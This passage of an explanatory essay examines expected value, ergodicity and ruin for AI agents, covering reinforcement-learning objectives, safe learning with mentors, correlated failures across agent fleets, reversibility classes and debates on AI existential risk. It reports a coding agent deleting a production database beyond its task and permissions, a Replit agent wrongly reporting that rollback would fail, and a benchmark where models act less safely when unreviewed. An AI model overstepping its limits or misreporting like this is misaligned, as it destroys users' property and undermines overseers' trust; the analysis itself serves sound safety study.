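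Expected value is therefore higher on the safe route for any robot with a long enough working life. Maximising expected value also gives a better plan than always taking the same route. A direct trip gains 9.1 points on average but carries a 1% chance of losing everything the robot would have earned later, so it is worth taking only if those later earnings come to less than 910 points. For a robot with a fixed number of trips to make, this is true only of the last 11, so it should avoid the crowd until then and cut through it on those trips. Maximising a time average over an infinitely long run can't single out this plan, because no finite number of trips affects that average.

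The same figure matters to an owner who can buy another robot. If a replacement costs less than 910 points, the direct route keeps earning the owner more per trip however many robots the crowd destroys, and the owner can treat each loss as a running cost.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a similar distinction in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They count an AI agent's performance as harmful only if its expected return is worse than if nobody had deployed it, and they measure how catastrophic it is by how much it undoes the benefits of past human activity. If we ignore the robot's price, a robot that makes several deliveries before it is destroyed does no harm by this definition.

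### Discounting

Reinforcement-learning programs usually give later rewards less weight. If they multiply the weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, after each trip, the direct route is worth 89.1/(1 − 0.99γ) points and the safe route 80/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 4,477 points and the safe route 8,000, so the safe route is better. With γ = 0.9, the values are 817 and 800, so the direct route through the crowd is better. The better route changes at γ ≈ 0.92.

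Discounting by time step makes the problem much worse, because the safe route also delivers its points later. If the robot receives each trip's points at the end of the trip, the direct route is worth more at any discount factor below about 0.9992 per step, and about twice as much at 0.99, a common setting. A robot trained with ordinary settings could learn to take the route that destroys it, even though no one decided that its survival was unimportant.

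Heavy discounting is sometimes right. A factor of 0.92 per trip would make sense if the delivery company had an 8% chance of closing down after every trip anyway. But engineers often choose the factor because it makes learning more stable, and then it doesn't reflect how long the robot will be useful. Baumann and colleagues leave open how discounting relates to ergodicity in reinforcement learning.

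### An algorithm that bets too much

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) let an agent choose what fraction of its wealth to stake on each toss of the coin that gains 50% or loses 40%. Staking everything maximises expected wealth whether the game lasts one toss or a thousand, but staking 25% maximises long-run growth.

They trained the agent for 100,000 episodes with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, with its settings unchanged. They then tested the agent in 100 runs of 1,000 tosses each, starting each run with 100. The median run ended with 0.00025, about what a constant stake of 69% would produce. The mean was 115. When they repeated the test a million times, the mean rose to about 48,010 because the larger sample included more of the rare runs with enormous winnings.

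Rewarding the agent for changes in the logarithm of its wealth raised the median to 5,645 and the mean over 100 runs to 15,883. The agent still had not found the best strategy, since a constant stake of 25% would give a median of about 50,000. In some training runs, it settled on staking nothing.

PPO was pursuing, if imperfectly, the objective its designers had set. Whether that objective was a mistake is the question that divided Samuelson and Kelly's followers. Baumann and colleagues think the ergodicity approach has an advantage because it doesn't rely on psychology and so applies to machines "devoid of a psyche". But a machine's owner has preferences even if the machine doesn't. Rewarding the agent for log wealth is mathematically the same as giving it logarithmic utility. An owner who cares about the average across a very large fleet might reasonably choose a different utility function.

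*Average-reward learning* fails on the coin, even though it maximises the reward per step over an unlimited time. It takes the expected value first and then extends the time without limit. The expected gain per toss keeps growing, so staking everything still looks best.

Average-reward learning does work for the delivery robot, whose long-run average is zero points per trip on the direct route and 80 on the safe one. The difficulty returns if every route is at least slightly dangerous. Suppose the safe route had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction per trip. Both long-run averages would then be zero, so average-reward learning would rank the routes equally, although the expected total would be 8,910 points on the direct route and about 800,000 on the safe one.

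### Three changes to the training

Researchers have tried transforming the rewards, adding a growth term to the objective, and training over repeated rounds.

The 2023 paper includes a method for learning a suitable transformation from data. The program first records how its total reward R changes over a run, then estimates v(u), the typical squared size of the next change when the total is u. The transformation is

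h(x) = ∫ du/√v(u), with the integral running up to x

The transformation h stretches the scale where changes are small and compresses it where they are large, so that changes in h are about the same size everywhere. It is linear for additive dynamics and logarithmic for multiplicative dynamics, which matches the ergodicity transformation. Training PPO on a transformation learned from one run of the coin game gave a median of 17,517.

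Baumann and colleagues also tried the method on two standard simulations, one in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright and one in which a jointed arm reaches for a target. After training, they changed the length of the pole or of part of the arm to see how well the agents coped. The transformation helped slightly with the pole, and only the agent that used it succeeded with the arm. These results are evidence that the transformation makes agents more robust to unfamiliar conditions, which is useful but isn't the same as avoiding ruin. It would do little for the delivery robot, because every trip on a given route adds the same number of points until the robot is destroyed, so there is no compounding to correct.

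A second method, from Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keeps the usual objective but mixes in an estimate of the growth rate:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × long-run growth rate

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. To estimate growth, the program adds up the rewards from N consecutive steps and takes the Nth root of the total, keeping its sign. They call this a modified geometric mean, although a true geometric mean is the root of a product. In their Moon-landing simulation, N was 2, so the growth term was a square root, like Cramer's utility function.

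This raised the median score in the landing simulation and, for most values of λ, in the pole-balancing one. The mean improved too, so the ordinary algorithm hadn't found the policy with the highest expected reward. The improvement may therefore have nothing to do with the difference between time averages and ensemble averages. The theory behind the method also assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes a robot that stays destroyed.

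Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, change the agent's training rather than its rewards. Their agent chooses between a safe option, which multiplies its wealth by a fixed factor, and a risky one, which multiplies it by either a larger factor or a factor below one. With the payoffs of the 50/40 coin and a safe option that leaves wealth unchanged, the coin gives higher expected wealth until the chance of tails reaches 55.6%, but a higher growth rate only until it reaches 44.3%. They report that neural networks trained in the ordinary way follow expected value, and that repeating the choice many times within each training episode can move them towards the growth-maximising policy.

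Repetition changes what an agent learns because the lucky runs that dominate the average become too rare to appear in the training data. It doesn't change which option has the higher expected wealth, which is the same after one round as after a hundred. Neglecting rare windfalls may lead the agent to bet more sensibly, but the same neglect is dangerous when the rare outcome is a disaster. If a route carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction on each trip, a robot has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 training trips without being destroyed.

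Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have applied all three methods only to fairly simple environments. Nobody yet has a principled measure of how non-ergodic the standard tests are, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from dealing with non-ergodicity.

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

The calculation for the delivery robot assumed that someone already knew the risk in the crowd. A robot that learns by trial and error may discover that risk only when someone attacks it. In a simulation this hardly matters, because the programmers can restart the robot. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for learning without resets, points out that separate training episodes limit how far the risk of failure can accumulate. Without them, an agent whose risk of failure at each step stays above some fixed positive level is certain to fail eventually.

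Thorough exploration makes failure even more likely. Cohen, Carpenter Catt and Hutter proved that an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in every computable environment will end up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability one, under an assumption about its actual environment. The agent must eventually try every sequence of actions, including the lethal ones, to be sure it hasn't missed a better strategy.

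*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the dilemma as a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to permanently high rewards and the other to permanently low ones. The agent has no safe way to find out which is which. Some theories of learning hide this problem by judging an agent only against what it could still achieve from its current position. A destroyed robot is then scored as performing perfectly from that point on, because nothing it could do would earn any reward.

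One way out is to ask someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can consult a mentor, such as a human driver in a self-driving car. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance μₜ of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Instead of adding up the payoffs, they multiply them:

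μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

This product is the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe in every round. It is also the expected value of an outcome worth 1 if the agent does so and 0 if it doesn't, so using it is consistent with expected-utility theory.

The standard for success does change. In learning theory, an agent usually succeeds if its average loss per round, compared with a good policy, shrinks to zero. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million rounds, and each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its average loss falls from 0.01% to 0.001% per round, but its chance of survival falls from 37% to 0.004%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of survival to approach zero.

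They prove that this is impossible in general unless the agent keeps asking for help at a steady rate. Suppose an agent will make a million decisions but can ask about only a thousand. It faces 10,000 kinds of situation, and learning about one kind teaches it nothing about the others. In at least 90% of these kinds, the agent must guess between two actions. If a wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the agent will make about 450,000 wrong decisions and have less than a 1 in 70,000 chance of survival, even though the mentor could have avoided catastrophe with certainty.

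The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy is also simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes, and if an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent then follows a standard learning algorithm most of the time, but asks for help whenever its situation is too different from every situation in which the mentor chose the proposed action. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's extra risk and its rate of asking both approach zero.

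How quickly this happens depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the proven limit on questions grows roughly as T^(5/6) if one number is enough, which is 100,000 for a million rounds, and as T^(41/42) with ten numbers, or about 720,000. These are worst-case limits, but they give little assurance that an agent in a complicated environment would soon manage alone. The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no sufficiently safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

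The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so any reward the agent loses by ruining its own prospects counts against it. The agent's average shortfall still approaches zero while it asks for help less and less often.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a cautious agent that maximises expected value almost all the time. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers make the agent treat a large negative reward, −L, as possible. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards from familiar behaviour, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. For example, if familiar behaviour earns 0.9 and L is 1,000, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of a permanent drop to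 −1,000 outweighs any possible improvement.

The agent hands control to a mentor when its predicted value falls too low, and also at random times so that it can learn. The random handovers become rarer over time, and the chance of one starting at the millionth step is 1%. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time. They also prove that it won't be the first to trigger any kind of event that a sufficiently short computer program could recognise. It could still be the first to cause a disaster that takes a longer program to recognise.

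An agent with no mentor can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives the agent a reward of zero for abstaining and at most 1 for acting, but the possible losses from acting have no limit. Caution works if some situations resemble ones the agent already understands, but if every situation is too unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out which actions are worth taking.

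## Many copies of one AI agent with access to irreversible actions

The delivery robot could destroy only itself, but software agents often have access to other people's property, and thousands of copies of one agent can run at once. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

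The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched login credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. A single nine-second request deleted the live database and the backups on the same volume.

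Crane restored a three-month-old backup. He spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars for which there was no longer any record. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

PocketOS eventually got all its data back. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the company keeps off-site copies in case of disaster and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", which is no longer accurate. The permanent loss was the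 working time of PocketOS and its customers.

A Replit user had a similar experience in July 2025, when the coding company's agent deleted data from a live database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent reported that a rollback wouldn't work, but the user recovered the data manually. In both cases, the people affected at first believed the loss was permanent.

Other Railway customers were also at risk. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee had told another customer that deletions through the same interface were immediate and permanent, although customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to cancel. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through that interface.

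### Ten thousand firms with the same agent

Suppose 10,000 firms each run a copy of one agent. Each copy takes 1,000 actions a day, and each action has a one-in-ten-million chance of ruining its firm. A copy takes 365,000 actions a year, so by the formula for repeated exposure, each firm has about a 3.6% chance of ruin every year.

If the failures are independent, about 358 firms fail each year, assuming new firms replace those that fail. The number varies little, and in 19 years out of 20 it is between about 320 and 395. If each failure costs $1 million, an insurer breaks even by charging each firm about $35,800 a year.

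Suppose instead that the whole risk comes from one shared flaw that affects every firm at the same moment, which is called a common-cause failure. All 10,000 firms fail together in 3.6% of years, and none fail in the rest. The expected number of failures is still 358 a year, but when the failure comes, the insurer has to pay $10 billion at once. If it charges the same premium and saves the money, it needs 28 years to cover that bill, and there is a 63% chance that the failure comes before then.

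| How firms fail | Expected failures per year | Chance that all fail in one year | Reserve per firm to pay all claims in 999 years out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 358 | Practically zero | $42,000 |
| A tenth of the risk is shared | 358 | 0.36% | $1 million |
| Four equal groups, each with its own flaw | 358 | 0.0002% | $500,000 |
| All the risk is shared | 358 | 3.6% | $1 million |

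Even if only a tenth of the risk is shared, a cautious insurer needs enough in reserve to cover the full cost of every firm's ruin, just as it would if all the risk were shared. Each firm might as well keep its own $1 million.

A shared flaw doesn't always cause simultaneous failures. Many Railway customers had the weakness that affected PocketOS, but their databases weren't all deleted that Friday. Suppose all 10,000 firms have the same flaw, and each copy of the agent triggers it independently. The copies together take ten million actions a day, so about one firm fails per day. If the developer notices the first failure and repairs every copy within a week, about eight firms fail instead of 358. Sharing a model is then an advantage because one repair protects everyone, but only if somebody acts on the first warning. The support thread shows that Railway staff knew about the permanent deletions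 before PocketOS lost its data.

Simultaneous failure needs a shared trigger as well as a shared flaw, such as a faulty update that reaches every copy on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model this kind of event in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In one of their simulations, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable financial losses with 99% confidence. The reserve per agent falls to $153 in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 if the agents share one underlying model. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the figures show the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size in real fleets.

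They also point out that a widely shared model is a more attractive target, so the expected loss might not stay the same. If an attack costs $5 million to develop and earns the attacker $1,000 per firm, it is profitable only if more than 5,000 firms have the same weakness. Moving 10,000 firms onto one model could therefore raise each firm's risk above 3.6%.

### Who receives the average

Somebody actually pays or receives the ensemble average if most failures are independent, the losses can be pooled, and the pool survives its worst years. Whether these conditions hold depends on whose losses we count.

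A firm that uses the agent either survives the year or fails, and the survival of 9,642 other firms doesn't help it. Insurance can change that. Collins describes an argument by Peters that people should buy insurance because it makes their wealth grow faster, whether or not they dislike risk. In the example, people have a 5% chance each period of losing 95% of their wealth. The expected loss is 4.75%, but uninsured wealth shrinks by 13.9% per period over the long run, because 0.05^0.05 ≈ 0.861. Any premium below 13.9% is therefore better than going uninsured, and an insurer with enough independent clients makes a profit on any premium above 4.75%. An investor who owns a small share of all 10,000 firms gets much the same protection without buying a policy. Neither arrangement works if one flaw can ruin every firm at once.

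Suppose one developer supplied all the agents, must compensate every ruined firm, and has $1 billion in assets. If failures are independent, it pays about $358 million a year, which it can recover by charging more for the agent. If they all come from one flaw, it goes bankrupt in 3.6% of years after paying a tenth of the claims, and pays nothing in other years. The expected harm is the same, but the developer's expected payment is only $36 million a year and its customers bear the rest. A developer that maximises its own expected profit may therefore have less reason to fix a shared flaw than to fix many independent ones, unless bankruptcy would cost it future profits worth far more than its present assets. Nagaraj and Lee find a related problem among the firms that run agents. When harm can spread from one firm to others, each firm spends too little on prevention.

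Society can usually survive the loss of 10,000 firms, because other businesses, workers and governments remain. But a flaw that makes all 10,000 fail together is still worse than independent failures, even though a country would lose an average of 358 of these firms a year over many centuries in either case. When 358 firms fail, their competitors can take over most of the customers, but when all 10,000 fail there may be nobody left in the industry to do so. If harm to society grows with the square of the number of failures in a year, the shared flaw is about 28 times as harmful on average as independent failures.

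Expected utility can represent this difference if the utility function applies to society's total loss in each year. Assessing each firm separately and adding up the results would miss this difference. Each of the 10,000 firms would have the same 3.6% risk, and the total would be the same whether the firms fail one at a time or all together.

### Floods, droughts and mixed strategies

Evolutionary biologists draw the same distinction between risks that individuals face separately and risks that hit a whole population. The gamblers in Collins's simulation prospered only when each animal's outcome was independent of the others'. In that case, some animals carrying a gene lose while others win, so the total number of copies of the gene grows at nearly the average rate.

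A gene for gambling needs enough initial copies to spread reliably. Collins also ran 10,000 simulations that each began with a single gambler instead of a large population. The gambling type failed to spread in 70% of them, even though each animal's luck was independent and the gamble was favourable on average.

When a risk hits everyone, a population can do better by splitting up. Collins borrows economist Andrew Lo's example of imaginary animals called tribbles, which breed once, in a valley or on a plateau, and have three offspring. In 75% of generations the sun shines and drought kills all the young on the plateau. In the other 25% it rains and a flood kills all the young in the valley.

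A tribble that breeds in the valley expects 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 surviving offspring, compared with 0.75 on the plateau. But if they all choose the valley, the first flood wipes them out, and the chance of avoiding one for ten generations is only 5.6%. If a fraction q breeds in the valley, the population's long-run growth factor per generation is

G = 3 × q^0.75 × (1 − q)^0.25

Long-run growth is highest at q = 0.75, where the population grows by about 71% per generation. The mean growth factor falls from 2.25 to 1.875, but no single flood or drought can kill the whole population.

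The biologist Alan Grafen explains why some tribbles breed on the plateau, even though their young have a 75% chance of dying there. He argues that what counts in evolution is an animal's share of the next generation. After a flood, the few plateau breeders are the parents of every survivor. When exactly a quarter of the population breeds on the plateau, each plateau breeder's larger share after a flood makes up for the greater chance of drought, and both choices give the same expected share.

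The firms can do the equivalent by using different models. If they divide themselves evenly among four models with unrelated flaws, 2,500 or more fail together in about one year in seven, instead of 10,000 in one year in 28. All four models would fail in the same year only about once in 600,000 years. The expected loss doesn't change, but other firms now nearly always survive to take over the work. This depends on the flaws being unrelated. Four models that all use Railway's old deletion interface would still share that weakness. If one model is clearly better than the others, dividing up also means that some firms use a worse model, just as the tribbles give up some of their average growth.

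### Review, undo and prevention

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability of default, times the fraction of the loan that the bank loses, times the amount it lent. Their version for agents is

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

An action's *blast radius* is how much it can reach, such as the number of accounts or records. The formula for repeated exposure gives the probability of at least one harmful action, counting each step as one exposure. Severity is the size of the harm times 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance that somebody notices the harm in time and repairs it. If people notice 90% of errors in time and can repair 80% of those, ψ is 0.72 and 28% of the harm remains.

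The three factors tend to rise together. In the simulation, an attack on an agent raises the hazard of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, cuts the recoverable share from 85% to 25% and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. Over a session of 12 steps, the formula gives about 240 times as much expected harm with an attack as without one. Multiplying the averages of the three factors therefore underestimates the expected loss, giving $838 per session when the true average is $1,775. This error is separate from the question of whether expected value is the right criterion.

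Their main result is that review and undo can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. They measure risk by the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Suppose the agent makes an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000 in 0.59% of sessions. Those sessions then make up about 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least $29,700. If the company's limit is $2,500, it can't meet that limit by undoing other errors. In their example, the company must make about 99% of these transfers impossible.

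The proof assumes that neither review nor undo has any effect on the irreversible action. This is true by definition for undo, and also true for a reviewer who sees the action only afterwards, but not for someone who must approve a transfer before it happens. In an earlier simulation in the same work, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, but they don't have time to examine everything. Review there reduces the chance of an irreversible catastrophe to about 0.066% per session, or about 660 catastrophes in a million sessions. Imperfect review therefore leaves some risk, which may be too high for a fleet that runs many sessions.

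Nagaraj and Lee also argue that financial reserves can't do for agents what they do for banks, partly because money can't make leaked data secret again. They are right that money can't undo such a loss, but people routinely insure against irreversible losses. Fire insurance, for example, pays for a new house when the old one burns down.

Prevention can also fail. Cursor's instructions prohibited destructive commands the user hadn't requested, but the agent ran one anyway. Crane also believed the token could only manage domains, a limit that would have made the deletion impossible. Crane complained that Railway gave every token full authority. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

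Removing review can also change what a model does. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models partly completed tasks and asked for the next action. The leading models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases when there was no safe way to do what the user asked, compared with 5% to 7% when there was one. The researchers then altered the scenarios so that nobody could check an action before it took effect, and 45 of 86 responses that had been safe became unsafe. Other AI models judged the responses and agreed with human judges on safety about 79% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, a company that measures an agent's hazard under supervision shouldn't assume the hazard will be the same without it.

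### Five classes of reversibility

People can't review every action of an agent that takes 1,000 a day. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides actions into five classes and proposes that reviewers concentrate on the actions that are hardest to undo.

| Class | What recovery requires | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone |
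| R1 | Restoring a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen or acted on | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Human help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone |

They classified 536 tools that agents can use, putting 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. An action the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

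The PocketOS deletion shows how hard it is to assign these classes. Railway's documentation described deletion through the API as permanent, which would make it R4. The same deletion through the website could easily be reversed for 48 hours. Railway's staff eventually recovered the data, so the deletion was R3, but neither Crane nor the agent could have known that beforehand.

Waghmare and Sufi's tests show that even R1 can be misleading. After an agent edited a file and a colleague edited a different paragraph, the researchers undid the agent's edit by restoring the saved copy. This erased the colleague's work in all four test files. Merging the changes kept the colleague's work, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted a row somebody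 had added later. Unsaved text in a simple web form came back when the researchers reopened a closed tab in Chromium or Firefox, but not in Safari.

The draft labels may also overstate how easily actions can be reversed. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, so his review isn't an independent check. Of the 148 he reached a decision on, he agreed with 75, rated 67 as harder to reverse and rated only six as easier.

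Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their system would have asked for approval. They could link 29 successful attacks to specific actions. The system would have asked before all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have caught 18. The system would have caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. The recordings all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody tested whether a person would have refused the requests.

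In the runs without an attack, the system would have asked for approval for 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or about 22%. At that rate, each of the 10,000 firms would have to answer about 217 requests a day, or about one every two minutes in an eight-hour working day. A reviewer under that pressure may start approving everything.

The classes leave out the size of the harm, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. An email that reveals one trivial fact to an outsider is R4, and so is the publication of every customer's bank details, so a company would still need estimates of probability and blast radius to decide which requests deserve the most attention. If thousands of firms rely on the same list of classes, the list can become a common cause of failure. If one dangerous tool were mislabelled R0, for example, every copy of the agent would be able to use it without asking.

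## The argument that AI development bets all of civilisation

Others can rebuild after 10,000 firms fail, but if civilisation were destroyed, nobody would be left to rebuild it. The blogger Scott Alexander based an argument about AI on this difference in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, a post from March 2023. He was responding to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had reminded people who fear AI that campaigners against nuclear power felt certain they were saving the world but, in his view, left it dependent on fossil fuels.

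Alexander agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power but thinks AI is different. His argument has four steps:

1. Technology is a good bet on the whole, because its benefits far exceed its harms.
2. Most technologies stake only a small part of what we have. More nuclear power might have meant another Chernobyl or two, but the world would have carried on.
3. A technology that could destroy the world stakes everything.
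4. Nobody should stake everything on a bet, "even when it's great".

The last step comes from the Kelly criterion, and Alexander's numbers for it are correct. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and pays even money, the Kelly stake is 50% of the player's wealth. A player who stakes everything on each of five tosses has a 0.75⁵ = 23.7% chance of winning them all and a 76% chance of ruin. The mean final wealth is still 7.6 times the starting sum, compared with 3.1 times for a Kelly player. Alexander then imagines ten technologies like AI, each with an even chance of going well or destroying us. Our chance of surviving all ten would be (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

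The second example doesn't need Kelly's formula, because almost anyone would refuse a series of bets that each had a 50% chance of causing extinction. The harder case is a bet with large benefits and a small chance of extinction, and there Alexander doesn't apply his own rule strictly. He grants that every technology has some risk of destroying the world and writes, "It's not that you should never do this." If he applied the rule strictly, he would have to reject vaccines too, as would anyone who maximises growth and puts an infinite penalty on ruin. He concludes that we should treat such risks differently from ordinary ones. Kelly's formula can't be used to work out how differently, because it is used to choose how much to stake, and here the amount can't be varied.

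### A bet that happens once

Several commenters on the post raised the familiar objection that Kelly's rule suits only people with logarithmic utility. A LessWrong post, *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility*, supports this objection with a game of 100 fair tosses in which heads triples the wager and tails loses it. Kelly's derivation in effect assumes exactly 50 heads and finds the best stake for that case, which is 25% of the player's wealth on each toss and would turn $100 into about $36,000.

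The assumption of an even split is a reasonable approximation for 100 tosses but can't be true for one. If civilisation faces a decision about advanced AI only once, Kelly's theorems about the long run don't apply, and the case for refusing has to rest on how bad we think ruin is. Someone with logarithmic utility would still refuse, but other cautious people might accept. Someone with Cramer's square-root utility who was offered a single chance to bet everything, double or nothing, on Alexander's 75% coin would expect 0.75 × √2 = 1.06 times their present utility, so they should accept. They would refuse only if the chance of winning were below 71%.

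So a person can be risk-averse and still reject the fourth step. But most people think that losing civilisation would be far worse than doubling its wealth would be good, and this is enough to justify a low limit on the risk. Aaronson's own limit, which he calls his "Faust parameter", is the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that it might be as high as 2%. If he is indifferent at 2%, he regards the catastrophe as 49 times as bad as the answers are good.

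### Many projects and one civilisation

Another commenter argued that Alexander had the analogy backwards, because AI research is a series of separate bets, not a single button marked "AI research". The chess program Stockfish was one bet, ChatGPT another, and the image generator Stable Diffusion a third. On this view, Kelly's advice is to make small bets and increase them if they go well.

This is sensible advice, and releasing a system in stages follows the same logic. But the commenter measures the stake by the size of the project, whereas in Kelly's formula the stake is what the player loses if the bet fails. An experiment that could end civilisation stakes everything even if it costs very little. Suppose developers divide a programme with a 2% risk of extinction into 100 projects with a 0.02% risk each. The chance that at least one of them causes extinction is still 1.98%. Dividing the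 work helps only if we can survive the early failures and learn from them.

Some commenters dismissed the risk because the models of early 2023 were so weak. One called them "turbocharged autocomplete" and said they produced babble when asked to reason. This objection has become much less convincing as models have improved.

A more interesting suggestion was to spread civilisation out so that a single failure would not destroy all of it. One commenter, who works on opening a frontier in space, pointed out that the regions of the world once had fairly independent economies, so one could fail without the others. Settlements beyond Earth might restore that protection, but another commenter thought a hostile AI could destroy those settlements too.

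### The longtermist version

Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a moral priority, and many of them use expected value to decide how. The Effective Altruism Forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* argues that using expected value this way could lead them to accidentally increase the risk of extinction. Its main example is a game that Tyler Cowen put to the philosopher William MacAskill, in which each round has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world. The post supposes that we play 200 rounds. In a simulation of 500 worlds, the last one ended after 59 rounds. The chance that any particular world lasts all 200 is about one in 1.4 billion.

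According to the post, everyone who judges actions by their consequences would refuse if asked about all 200 rounds in advance. They could therefore reject the game and still hold that every life counts equally. A commenter replied that this is wrong about anyone who is truly risk-neutral. Such a person cares only about expected happiness, which after 200 rounds is 1.8²⁰⁰, or about 10⁵¹, times the present amount. Even someone with square-root utility should accept all 200 rounds, since each one multiplies their expected utility by 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27.

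The post recommends expected value for single gambles and time averages for repeated ones that compound. It acknowledges that a single press of the button remains a problem for utilitarians. This matters here because the decision about AI may be closer to a single press. The commenter also saw no need for two theories, because the same utility function can be almost straight when a few lives are at stake and strongly curved when everyone's are. It can therefore imply risk-neutrality in the first case and caution in the second.

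The post uses the example of "virus hunting", in which laboratories look for or create dangerous viruses in order to prepare vaccines. According to the post, donors who keep funding whichever project has the highest expected value may end up raising the risk of extinction. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak that ends civilisation. The first prevents a natural risk of 3 in 10,000, and each further laboratory prevents half as much as the one before. The second still reduces total risk slightly, but the third increases it. Donors who recalculate before funding each laboratory will stop at two, but those who keep using the first laboratory's figures will fund more and raise the risk. Using time averages wouldn't correct their out-of-date estimate.

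### When refusing is dangerous too

Many of Alexander's commenters objected that, while a gambler can leave a casino with their money, civilisation has no similarly safe option, because nuclear war and engineered pandemics could destroy it even if nobody builds advanced AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. Deploying an AI system carries a one-off 2% risk of extinction, but if humanity survives deployment, the system halves the background risk to 0.05% a year. The chance of surviving n years is 0.999ⁿ without deployment and 0.98 × 0.9995ⁿ with it.

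| Years | Survival without deployment | Survival with deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| 40 | 96.08% | 96.06% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 76.3% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 59.4% |

The two survival probabilities are equal at n = ln 0.98 / ln(0.999/0.9995), which is a little over 40 years. Dividing the one-off risk of 2% by the 0.05 percentage points that deployment takes off the annual risk gives roughly the same answer. Over any longer period, survival is more likely with deployment.

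None of this counts the wealth, medicine or knowledge that AI might bring. Someone who wanted only to maximise humanity's chance of surviving the century would deploy the system, while someone with the same aim for only the next 20 years would not. The rule "never stake everything" doesn't settle whether to deploy, because both options could end in the loss of everything.

The answer depends heavily on the probabilities, as several commenters told Alexander. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson puts the chance that superintelligent AI destroys all humans at 2%. He jokes that he took the geometric mean of about 50%, which his rationalist friends might consider sane, and about 0.1%, which his other friends might.

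| One-off risk | Chance of surviving ten such gambles | Deployment improves survival after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 2 years |
| 2% | 82% | 40 years |
| 10% | 35% | 211 years |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,385 years |

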